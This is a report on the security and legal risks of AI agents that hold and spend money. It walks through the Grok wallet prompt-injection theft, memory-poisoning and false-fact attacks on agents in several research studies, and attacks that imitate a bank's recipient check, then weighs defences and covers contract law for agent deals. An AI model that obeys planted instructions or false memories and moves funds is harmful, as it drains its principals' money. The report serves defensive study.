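Bankr lets people create and send tokens by writing to its bot in public posts on X. It opens a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created it. ForkLog reported that Grok had made 270,000 dollars from the token.

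On 4 May 2026 Bankr's bot announced that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens out of Grok's wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, somebody sent Grok a post in Morse code, and Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply. The translation tagged Bankr's bot and contained an order to send the tokens. The bot treated this as an order from the wallet's owner and carried it out, without anyone having stolen a key.

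The wallet could make the transfer because it held a Bankr membership token, which widened its permissions. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had found it in the wallet beforehand. If it was a gift, a stranger could widen the permissions of someone else's account, since anyone can send a token to a public address.

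The ledger shows that 3 billion DRB moved from Grok's wallet to another address on Base. The Morse message is not on the ledger and has disappeared from X, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's posts about it. Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000, but as with Lobstar Wilde, these are paper values. The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, probably for less.

Much of the rest comes from Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer:

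- Whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and neither Bankr nor xAI's staff do. But Bankr's software could get a transfer signed on the strength of a public post, so it hardly mattered who held the key.
- An earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's replies, to stop one AI from passing planted orders to another, and a rewrite of the software left this block out. An older report supports part of this. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* describes how Bankr stopped answering Grok in March 2025. The reason it gives is that Grok's suggestions had led to 17 new tokens, so only Bankr's word supports the security motive.
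- The attacker returned 80 percent of the money. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, disputes Bankr's framing. It calls the case theft and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. The other 20 percent was still under discussion when BeInCrypto reported on the case.

### False memories

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because a fact was missing from its memory. An attacker can also add a false fact to an agent's memory. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on ElizaOS, a popular framework for agents with wallets. They started with a simpler attack, a reply on X asking the agent for 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real money. The attack stopped working when they marked other people's posts as data and told the model not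 to obey anything inside the marks.

Next they wrote to the agent on Discord, a chat service. Their message contained an invented record of earlier exchanges and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked it on X to send ether, the agent retrieved the false record and paid the researchers instead. The framework kept one memory for all users and platforms, and nothing checked whether the events in it had happened.

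The same team built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks such as transfers, trades and votes, with 564 planted instructions. The instructions appeared either in the results of the agent's tools or in its memory of earlier work. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best of the four models, did as follows on the trading tasks:

| What the developer told the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks through tool results that worked | Attacks through memory that worked |
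|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 74 of 78 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Beware of planted instructions | 73 of 78 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Ask the user before any transaction | 61 of 78 | 0.2% | 36% |

The researchers planted the false memories themselves, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could do it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested that step on newer models by planting text in news articles, legal filings and other documents that a user might share with an assistant. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to steer later actions. When a later conversation brought up a false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model.

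A price list that the purchasing agent read in June could therefore redirect a payment in August, and normal testing might miss the problem. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) did 91 to 97 percent of their ordinary tasks correctly, yet false memories shifted 55 to 67 percent of their answers towards the attacker's target.

### False facts

Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) used text in a merchant's listings to attack shopping agents that use AP2, the protocol for signed mandates. They tested the small Google models that AP2's sample agents run on by default. An instruction to look up another customer's payment details worked 90 percent of the time, and an instruction to alter the cart worked 56 percent of the time. A single false statement about stock, or about which product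 had replaced which, moved the agent to a more expensive item 73 percent of the time.

A model can learn to distrust commands in a product listing, but false claims are harder to reject because listings are supposed to contain facts. One false statement worked on all 17 Google models that researchers tried, though it worked only 1.2 percent of the time on a model from another company. A customs supplier could falsely claim that its 20-cent service still uses last year's tariff and that careful buyers choose the 35-cent one. The agent would then sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which reported an earlier test of AP2, pointed out that the cryptography can't detect this deception because it happens before the signature.

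### Would the defences have saved Grok's tokens?

Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 ledger requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Successful attacks on single-step tasks fell from 103 of 121 to 2, and the model did slightly better on ordinary tasks. However, the test attacks resembled the training examples, and a real attacker would try something different. Training adds no delay to a payment. It might have taught Grok not to write out payment orders addressed to a bot, but Grok was asked to translate Morse code, which is a normal request. Bankr's software received a plain order from the right account, so better training probably wouldn't have made it refuse. A firm also can't easily buy this protection, because Louck and colleagues found that a model's resistance to attack did not track its price or general ability.

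**Filtering what the model reads.** Some filters are fast, but attackers can adapt to them. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a bill contains a hidden order to pay an attacker. When a filter removes the order, the benchmark rewords it to get past the filter. Morse code would defeat a filter that looks for English commands, and by the time the message reached Bankr it looked like any other order. A cruder filter that ignored everything Grok wrote would have stopped the transfer without slowing Bankr down. Bankr says it lost that block in the rewrite and has since replaced it with a stricter one. Such a block covers only the chatbots that someone has listed. Filters also help less with memory attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection cover these attacks only in part.

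One defence is to separate reading from signing, so that one program reads strangers' text but cannot pay, and another pays without reading that text. Grok and Bankr were already separate programs, but the attack worked because Bankr accepted free text from Grok as an order. The separation would have worked if Bankr had accepted orders only through a channel that strangers could not influence, such as a form in the owner's account. For the customs order, the reading program could be limited to passing on a supplier number and a price, though a lie could still affect which supplier it picked.

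The form would take the owner a few seconds. More general designs have larger drawbacks. According to Louck and colleagues, CaMeL, which separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that can act, completes several percentage points fewer tasks. MELON runs the model again to compare its answers, which adds seconds to each request.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer, whatever Grok wrote, and a cap on the number of tokens would have reduced the loss. Bankr's documentation describes recipient lists and a read-only mode, but the owner of an account has to turn them on. In this case the owner was a chatbot, and according to Bankr, nobody at xAI managed the wallet. AP2 has a similar gap. It relies on the limits in its mandates to contain a deceived agent, but Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with a person present leaves those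 limits empty, and the checking code accepts an empty list.

The largest test of such limits uses attacks from a contest in which the company APort offered 6,500 dollars to anyone who could talk a payment agent in a simulated bank into breaking its rules. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed the 4,371 attempts against 14 recent models, with and without fixed code that compared each payment with the rules. At the three levels where the bank allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. They still made a permitted payment in 25,370 of the runs with the check. The check added no measurable delay to responses that took 8 seconds or more. APort makes the check, but the result is unsurprising because the code only has to test whether a recipient is on a list. Every run was an attack, so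 the test doesn't show how often the check would block legitimate payments.

The 140 failures also came from very few people. One trick, from only eight sessions, accounted for 112 of them. These attackers wrote text that looked like the output of the bank's own recipient check, and seven of the 14 models treated it as genuine. A firm that looked only at the average, about one failure in 550 runs, would underestimate what one skilled attacker can do. The fixed code did not use the conversation and looked up the recipient itself.

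A check made before signing can also be out of date by the time the ledger executes the transaction, because a contract's owner may have replaced its code or raised a token's fee. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built a wallet that repeats the important checks on the ledger and cancels the whole transaction if one fails. For example, the wallet must end with at least the expected balances, and the payee must receive the full amount. Ghosh compared the wallet with other defences on 260 invented scenarios and ran the AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 of them.

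| Defence | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless ones let through |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed contracts, functions and recipients | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 |
| Simulation and fixed rules before signing | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 |
| The same, with checks repeated on the ledger | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 |
| AI reviewer | 35 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| AI reviewer that also sees the simulation | 35 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

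In one attack, the owner of an exchange contract replaced its code after the check. The AI reviewer approved two of five such transactions without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation had run on the harmless version. The nine attacks that got past the full system were slow drains, made up of many trades that each lost about 1.8 percent. A total budget of 5,000 dollars kept the loss from each attack below that amount.

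Ghosh wrote both the defence and the attacks, so the percentages are weak evidence about real thefts. The system's rule on recipients would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet. It takes about 0.2 seconds and adds 41,000 units of gas, which Ghosh puts at between 10 cents and 3 dollars on Ethereum, depending on the price of gas. That is too much for a 20-cent record, though cheaper ledgers would charge far less. For a plain USDC payment, a list of approved recipients and a spending cap provide most of the same protection.

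**Human approval above a threshold.** A person who had to confirm any transfer above 1,000 dollars would probably have stopped this one, but Grok's wallet had nobody to ask. Approval is by far the slowest defence, because a manager may take hours to answer. Patlan and colleagues call it a last resort that defeats the purpose of automation. That is true if the manager has to approve everything. If the parts maker's agent makes 5,000 payments of 40 dollars a month and each takes a minute to review, the manager spends

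5,000 ÷ 60 = 83 hours

a month on them. With a threshold of 400 dollars, the manager would normally see none of them, and the customs order would need one approval. As with a spending cap, the threshold has to apply to the running total.

The approval screen should show the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, because the agent's own summary may repeat the lie that deceived it. Even then, the manager sees only an address that the firm has never paid before, so the manager should confirm it with the supplier through a channel other than the agent's messages.

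## Flawed contracts and the power to stop them

The parts maker can lose money through a flaw in an escrow contract's code even if nobody deceives its agent. The agent might lock 2,000 dollars in a contract that the firm has approved, name the right supplier and stay within its mandate, but anybody who finds the flaw may be able to take what the contract holds.

### Correct execution of wrong code

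On 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error to take about 128 million dollars from Balancer, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Ethereum and several other ledgers. Contracts calculate in whole units, so they have to round fractions up or down. Suppose an exchange contract sells a token for 1.9 units of USDC and rounds the total down. Somebody who buys 1,000 tokens pays the correct 1,900 units, but somebody who buys one token pays 1 unit, a little over half the price.

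A rounding error of USDC's smallest unit, a millionth of a dollar, gains the buyer less than the network fee, so a tester who notices it may think it harmless. The error becomes profitable only in special conditions, such as when a pool holds so few tokens that a single unit matters. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that repeated trades distorted the price that Balancer's contracts calculated, and that the theft took less than 30 minutes.

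The validators correctly ran the code as written, and the transfers became final like any others. The ledger holds the code but no record of what the developers meant it to do. The checks around an agent don't help either, because a simulation runs the same faulty code and a mandate covers only what the agent pays into a contract, not what strangers later take out.

Two security companies had reviewed Balancer's code before the attack. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the company's auditors flagged the rounding in a related type of pool in October 2021, but they couldn't tell whether anybody could profit from it and recorded its severity as undetermined. In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that attackers later robbed, but the faulty library was outside the agreed scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write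 that their company, OpenZeppelin, had audited earlier versions, before the flaw came in. A firm that relies on an audit should therefore check which version and which parts of the code it covered.

The firm can also limit how much it leaves in a contract and for how long. Assume a 2 percent chance each year that somebody empties the escrow. The expected loss on the customs order, with the money locked for a week, is

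2,000 × 0.02 × 7/365 = 0.77 dollars

If the agent instead kept 50,000 dollars in an exchange contract all year to earn fees, the expected loss at the same risk would be 1,000 dollars. If the agent has approved a flawed contract to collect USDC, the approved sum is also at risk, even if the firm has deposited nothing.

### How well AI finds the flaws

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a contract, a private copy of the ledger from the time of the theft, and an hour to write a program that increases the agent's balance. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took 550 million simulated dollars.

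Models may have read about well-known thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models succeeded on 19 of them, for up to 4.6 million dollars. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that sum, so the success rate is a steadier measure than the dollar total.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently published token contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, and exploiting them in simulation yielded 3,694 dollars. One contract had a function that should only have calculated a reward but also credited it to the caller, and the other didn't check who was collecting its fees. Four days later a real attacker independently found the second flaw and took about 1,000 dollars.

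GPT-5's scan cost 3,476 dollars in total, or 1.22 dollars a contract. That is

3,476 ÷ 2 = 1,738 dollars

for each flaw found, slightly less than the average haul of 1,847 dollars. The researchers also found that each new Claude generation, about every two months, needed 22 percent fewer tokens for a successful attack. If costs kept falling at that rate for a year, the figure would be

1,738 × 0.78⁶ = 391 dollars

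That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that being small no longer protects a contract. A shared escrow is a much better target. If 5,000 customers each had 2,000 dollars in it, a thief could take 10 million. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on how complex its code was. Giving every order its own copy of the escrow would help less than it seems, because the copies would share any flaw. In one test GPT-5 took 1.12 million dollars, while Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million by attacking many contracts with the same weakness.

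The escrow's developer can run the same scan for about a dollar before anybody deposits money, whereas an attacker has to scan about 1,400 contracts to find one flaw. But the developer has to find every flaw in the contract, because an attacker needs only one.

Developers also have to repair the flaws they find. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models detect, exploit and repair flaws, using cases from a collection of 541 past thefts. The median theft brought in 49,000 dollars. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score on each task.

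| Task | What the agent receives | What earns the score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The contract's address | Naming the type of flaw and the faulty function | 37.5% |
| Exploit | Also the type of flaw and the function | The share of the original thief's profit that the agent takes | 43.7% |
| Patch | Also the original theft | Blocking the theft while past legitimate transactions still work | 23.4% |

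(One table in the paper gives the older GPT-5.2 a score of 24.5 percent on patching, and another gives it 17.5.)

The agents in the exploit task already knew where the flaw was, so the scores don't show that AI is better at attacking than at finding flaws. Repair is hard because the new code must block thefts and still let legitimate customers use the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9 percent of the thefts but passed only 1.1 percent of the cases, because its new code nearly always stopped legitimate customers too. The agents had only 30 minutes for each case, and a developer who knows the code and has its tests should do better.

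Memory probably helped Claude Opus 4.7 with detection, since the model scored 36 percent on thefts from before 2025 and 21 percent on later ones. Its exploitation score fell less, from 45 to 39 percent.

*Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported working attacks on 94 percent of 104 simple contracts with known flaws, and on nine of 11 real contracts with catalogued flaws. The best model in *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had succeeded on 67 percent of a similar set of simple contracts, but it reproduced only four of about 38 real thefts. The simple contracts are close to textbook examples, so success on them is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a live escrow.

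Working attacks also help defenders decide which warnings matter. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 4,364 contracts that researchers had reported as vulnerable, which found that about 75 percent were not exploitable. An agent that tries each suspected flaw on a copy of the ledger can address the question that Balancer's auditors left open in 2021. A failed attempt doesn't prove the code is safe, though, because another model or a new method may succeed.

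Models newer than GPT-5.5 are now available and probably score higher on both attack and defence. A contract's clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because most of that record comes from years when attackers had worse tools. Balancer's flaw, for example, had been in the code for years.

### The DAO and the 2016 fork

Someone needs the power to step in when a contract that holds money is flawed. In 2016 nobody had that power over The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors had put in ether worth about 150 million dollars, roughly a seventh of all ether. The contract paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance, and in June an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth some 50 million dollars, into a separate fund.

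The contract's rules locked the money there for about four weeks, during which Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Most operators of computers on the network chose to install it, and the change took effect in July. A minority kept the old record, in which the theft was not reversed, and that ledger still runs as Ethereum Classic. This type of split is called a hard fork.

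Supporters of the fork saw an obvious theft and a chance to reverse it before the attacker could spend the money. Opponents replied that The DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description of it, so the attacker had arguably done only what the terms allowed. They also feared that a network that had reversed one transaction would face demands to reverse others. The opponents believed that users of a ledger should be able to rely on its code running as written, whatever the result, while the supporters thought that people who keep a shared record may correct it when nearly all of them agree that something has gone wrong.

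The fork showed that finality depends partly on which software people choose to run, but a business cannot rely on a fork to recover lost money. Ethereum's operators would certainly not split the network over 2,000 dollars, and even large losses may go unrecovered. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, which froze about 514,000 ether. A proposal to restore the wallets failed, and nobody can move the money.

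Operators of smaller ledgers intervene more readily. After the Balancer theft, the operators of the ledger Berachain recovered 12.8 million dollars through a hard fork, AMBCrypto reports. StakeWise, a service for staking ether, recovered another 20 million itself. Recoveries at that point totaled about 33 million, a quarter of the loss. But operators who can quickly agree on a rescue could also agree to move somebody's money for a worse reason.

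### Upgrades, delays and pause keys

Developers can keep more control over a contract than The DAO's developers did. An upgradeable contract forwards its calls to a second contract, which the holder of the upgrade key can replace. Of the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench, 153 involved an upgradeable contract. In the other 388 (72 percent), nobody could have patched the code.

A misused upgrade key can do more damage than a flaw in the contract. In February 2025, attackers tricked signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into approving an upgrade that replaced its wallet contract's code with their own. They took about 1.5 billion dollars, more than ten times the Balancer loss. The upgrade needed several people to sign, but the attackers had tampered with the signing page so that it showed a routine transfer.

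A time lock reduces this risk by requiring a delay between announcing an upgrade and applying it. If Bybit's wallet had delayed every upgrade by a day, its staff would probably have noticed the change and cancelled it. But a time lock also delays repairs, and announcing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is. A two-day time lock would have been useless against a theft that took less than 30 minutes.

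Developers can add a pause key, which stops the contract at once but can't move money or change the code. Its holder can do less harm than the holder of an upgrade key, though a dishonest one could freeze everybody's funds and demand payment to release them. Some contracts limit this risk by letting the pause key expire. Balancer did so. On the day of the theft, it paused the pools it still could, but announced that many of the robbed pools had been running for years and that it could no longer pause them.

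| Design | If the code has a flaw | If somebody steals or misuses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | Users can only withdraw before a thief does | There is no key |
| Upgrades take effect at once | The developer can repair it quickly | New code can take everything |
| Upgrades wait for a time lock | A repair comes too late for a theft in progress | Users can leave first, if the contract lets them |
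| Pause key only | The developer can stop the losses but not repair the code | The holder can freeze the money but not take it |
| Pause key and time-locked upgrades | The developer stops the losses now and repairs the code later | The holder can freeze the money at once, and take it only after the delay |

The last design lets the key that can do less harm act quickly. It works only if somebody is watching, so Trail of Bits recommends automated alerts. It also recommends limiting how fast money can leave. If an escrow that holds 10 million dollars lets out at most 1 percent of that an hour, a 30-minute theft costs at most 100,000 dollars. But if all the honest customers wanted to withdraw at once, it would take 100 hours.

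Escrow complicates these protections. A time lock helps only people who can withdraw during the delay, and under ERC-8183, the draft standard for agents' escrow, the parts maker can't withdraw alone once it has funded the job. If the job lasts seven days and upgrades take effect after two, the parts maker could see a malicious upgrade coming but be unable to withdraw its money on its own. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest job, or upgrades should apply only to new jobs. A pause can also hurt the supplier. If the deadline passes while the contract is frozen, anybody could trigger the refund as soon as it reopens, even though the evaluator never had a chance to approve the file. The code should therefore extend the deadline by the length of the pause.

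For the customs order, the parts maker can reasonably accept an escrow with a pause key, slow upgrades and several independent key holders. A contract that nobody can change is better if its code is short and many people have tested it.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) requires some smart contracts to have a way to stop. Article 36 applies to smart contracts that carry out agreements to make data available. The duty falls on the vendor of the application or, if there is none, on anyone whose business involves deploying such contracts for others. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists the requirements:

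- robust access controls;
- archiving of the transaction data and the contract's code;
- a mechanism for safe termination or interruption;
- consistency with the data-sharing agreement that the contract carries out.

The customs order is probably outside the article, because the escrow pays for work and doesn't itself give anybody access to data. The article would more clearly cover a contract that opened a database of tariff rulings to the parts maker's agent after each payment. The article also exempts contracts that a firm develops only for its own use.

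According to the Act's recital 104, which DATUREX reproduces, stopping the contract implies that both parties consent. Code can enforce this by requiring both signatures. This works when two firms both want to end a deal, but it is little help during a theft, when a pause key has to work within minutes and the other party may be a stranger or the thief.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* reports concern that such a "kill switch" could be nearly impossible on a ledger that is open to all and controlled by nobody. The difficulty is narrower, because a vendor can build a stop function into a contract on Ethereum without controlling Ethereum, as pause keys show. The requirement does conflict with contracts that deliberately have no controller, and a vendor can't add a stop function to a contract that is already on the ledger and has no upgrade key.

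The EU may repeal Article 36. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept the deletion, on the grounds that no agreed standards define terms such as "robustness", that the assessment vendors must carry out is unclear, and that safe termination may not be compatible with ledgers that nobody can alter.

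In the same month, Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), opposed the deletion in that draft, warning that it could leave a regulatory gap. He wants to keep minimum requirements for security and control but make them clearer. The draft doesn't explain how a contract without a controller could meet them. One answer would be to require vendors to disclose who, if anyone, can stop or change a contract and how quickly, without requiring that someone be able to.

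The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and negotiations can begin once Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in Parliament's largest group had at one point stopped work there. A similarly named law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed in July 2026, but it amends the AI Act and does not change Article 36. Vendors whose smart contracts carry out data-sharing agreements therefore still have to provide a way to stop those contracts.

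## When an agent's deal binds its principal

A stop function can halt a smart contract, but the two firms may still owe each other something. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the supplier's price of 20 cents a record as 20 dollars:

10,000 × 20 = 200,000 dollars

The agent accepts that price by message. The firm's smart account won't pay more than 2,000 dollars, so the firm has lost nothing yet. But the limit didn't stop the agent from promising to pay more. If the agent's message created a legal contract, the supplier can do the work and sue for the other 198,000 dollars.

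### A contract that nobody read

An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side can conclude the deal by agreeing to it. An acceptance is agreement to the offer's terms, in words or by conduct. Intention means that both sides want the deal to be legally binding. Courts mostly judge this by how a reasonable person would have understood what the parties said and did.

In the customs order, the supplier's agent quotes a price and the purchasing agent accepts it. Intention is harder to establish, because nobody at either firm knew of the deal when the agents made it.

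In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, removes that objection. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that from their conduct. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York, but it requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The UETA's drafters described such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

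The international counterpart is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has legal force only in states that enact it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The law covers programs whether or not they always give the same output for the same input, so it includes agents driven by language models.

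Because of the word "solely", a court can still refuse to enforce the deal if the parties never agreed on a price, one of them made a serious mistake, or another law requires a human decision. Under Article 10, a firm can't excuse breaking a law or contract by pointing out that it used an automated system.

### Where the Model Law applies

UNCITRAL's records list no state that has enacted the Model Law, though a state could have copied the text without telling the Commission. A status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has no column for it, and a list of 2025 enactments from UNCITRAL (2026) doesn't include it. By contrast, more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024.

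Two projects may speed up adoption of the newer UNCITRAL texts. The Commonwealth has written a single model statute to help its members adopt them, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In a May note, UNCITRAL (2026) outlined a similar consolidated text that carries over the rules on automated contracts almost word for word.

Deals between programs can be valid without the Model Law. A 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts already has a rule like Article 5, and 20 countries have ratified it, according to Kern's *From Code to Consent*. Elsewhere, validity depends on national law. Most German legal writers treat an AI system as its user's tool and reason that the user intends whatever it declares. A statute in the United Arab Emirates makes the business owner accountable for technology that trades on the firm's behalf.

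Some countries, including Argentina and Viet Nam, require written contracts for international sales of goods, and Kern concludes that an AI system can't make a binding declaration there. That seems too strict where the 2005 convention applies, because the convention counts an electronic message as writing if the parties can consult it later. The customs order is for a service, so the problem would arise only if the agent bought castings or other goods.

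The other risk is that a firm may rely on its home country's law to argue that it never consented. Kern thinks a party can always do this, but the European Union's rule allows it only where applying the contract's own law would be unreasonable. A supplier that put an agent online to sell to foreigners would have trouble meeting that condition.

### Whose act it is

A valid contract also needs two parties, and the legal rule of attribution determines who is treated as having performed an automated act. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, any procedure the parties agreed on, such as a marketplace's rules, applies first. When two programs deal with each other for the first time on a public ledger, there is usually no agreed procedure, so the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

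UNCITRAL's guide suggests identifying that person by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the act, what type of contract it was, and what is usual in the trade. All of these point to the parts maker. The company that hosts the agent or supplies its model is not the user, although the parts maker may have a separate claim against it. If an employee set the agent up, Article 7 attributes the agent's act to the employee, and ordinary agency law determines whether the employee was acting for the firm.

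The parts maker can't get out of the deal just by showing that it never expected a price of 200,000 dollars. Under Article 7, surprise alone isn't a reason to deny attribution, and the user doesn't need to have known what the system did. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in a dispute between Air Canada and a passenger named Moffatt. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the airline's chatbot wrongly stated that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline tried to shift liability to the chatbot itself, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

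Article 7 links a system's output to a person. It doesn't help decide whether a message came from the parts maker's system, which would be in dispute if a thief had copied the agent's key. It also leaves open whether the person has to pay.

### The deal for 200,000 dollars

Article 8 gives the parts maker a possible defence. The supplier can't rely on the agent's act if both of these are true:

- the parts maker could not reasonably have expected the act;
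- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the parts maker didn't expect it.

Article 8 is optional. Some of the delegations that drafted the Model Law thought existing rules on mistake were enough, so a state can enact the rest without it. The parties can also agree to exclude it. UNCITRAL's guide treats the article as an exception to the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. The exception covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but still produce a surprising output.

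The result depends on how the agent came to agree to the price.

| What happened | Could the parts maker have expected it? | Should the supplier have known? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier lists 20 cents a record, and the agent offers 20 dollars | Probably not | Yes, the offer is 100 times the list price | The supplier can't enforce the price |
| The supplier lists no price and quotes 20 dollars, and the agent accepts | Arguable | Only if the supplier knows that others charge far less | Uncertain |
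| The supplier plants text in its catalogue that makes the agent raise its offer | Probably not | Yes | The supplier can't enforce the price |
| The agent bargains badly and agrees to 3,000 dollars | Yes | No | The deal binds the parts maker |

The first condition may become harder to meet as evidence about agents accumulates. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which shopping agents paid well above the user's maximum budget in 10 percent of purchases, and in nearly 20 percent when the budget was in the middle of the range. A supplier could argue that any firm using such an agent should expect overspending. The parts maker's best reply is that overspending by a tenth is foreseeable but overspending a hundredfold is not. The guide supports this reply by describing unexpected acts as ones the party would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

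On the second condition, the parts maker can strengthen its position by showing the supplier a signed limit of 2,000 dollars before they deal. A supplier that has seen the limit can hardly claim it believed a price of 200,000 dollars was genuine. But the supplier then knows the most the parts maker will pay and has little reason to quote less.

Article 8 would let the parts maker deny that a contract exists or that it includes the price of 200,000 dollars, but it wouldn't change the price to 2,000 dollars. Other rules determine whether the supplier can charge the usual price for the work if it has already delivered the file, and whether the parts maker can recover money it has already paid.

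### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is from Singapore. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, cut the exchange off from outside market prices. One of its customers was a trading firm, B2C2, whose program sold ether for bitcoin. B2C2's programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when market data was missing. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the fallback was

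10 ÷ 0.04 = 250

times the market rate. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It bought ether for them automatically at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible. It argued that the contracts were void for mistake, a doctrine under which one side's mistake about a basic term can void a contract if the other side knew of it. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

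In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four votes to one. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning they did exactly what their code prescribed, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the trades. The contracts would have failed if the programmer had expected only mistaken buyers to trade at the fallback price and had set it to exploit them. The court found that the programmer had set it as a precaution against missing data.

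The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on seeing the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times too high would have suspected an error at once. Mance's test gives the parts maker a good defence against being held to its purchasing agent's offer of 20 dollars a record. The majority's test probably doesn't, because the supplier's programmer is unlikely to have planned for a buyer who confused cents with dollars.

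### Whose knowledge counts when the program learns

The majority's test works because a programmer writes each rule. Gilbert + Tobin explain that an airline can be said to intend a fare it has never seen, since it wrote the formula that sets fares. Nobody writes a rule that makes a language model accept 20 dollars a record. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and a manager at the parts maker typed the instructions, but none of them had this price in mind.

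If a court still considered only what the people behind the program had foreseen, it would nearly always find that they had foreseen nothing, and the mistake defence would fail in the cases where buyers need it most. Suppose the supplier's agent writes in its log that the buyer seems to have confused cents with dollars and that the agent should accept quickly. A human salesperson who wrote that note would lose the case, but under the programmer test the supplier could keep the deal because no person there had known of the mistake.

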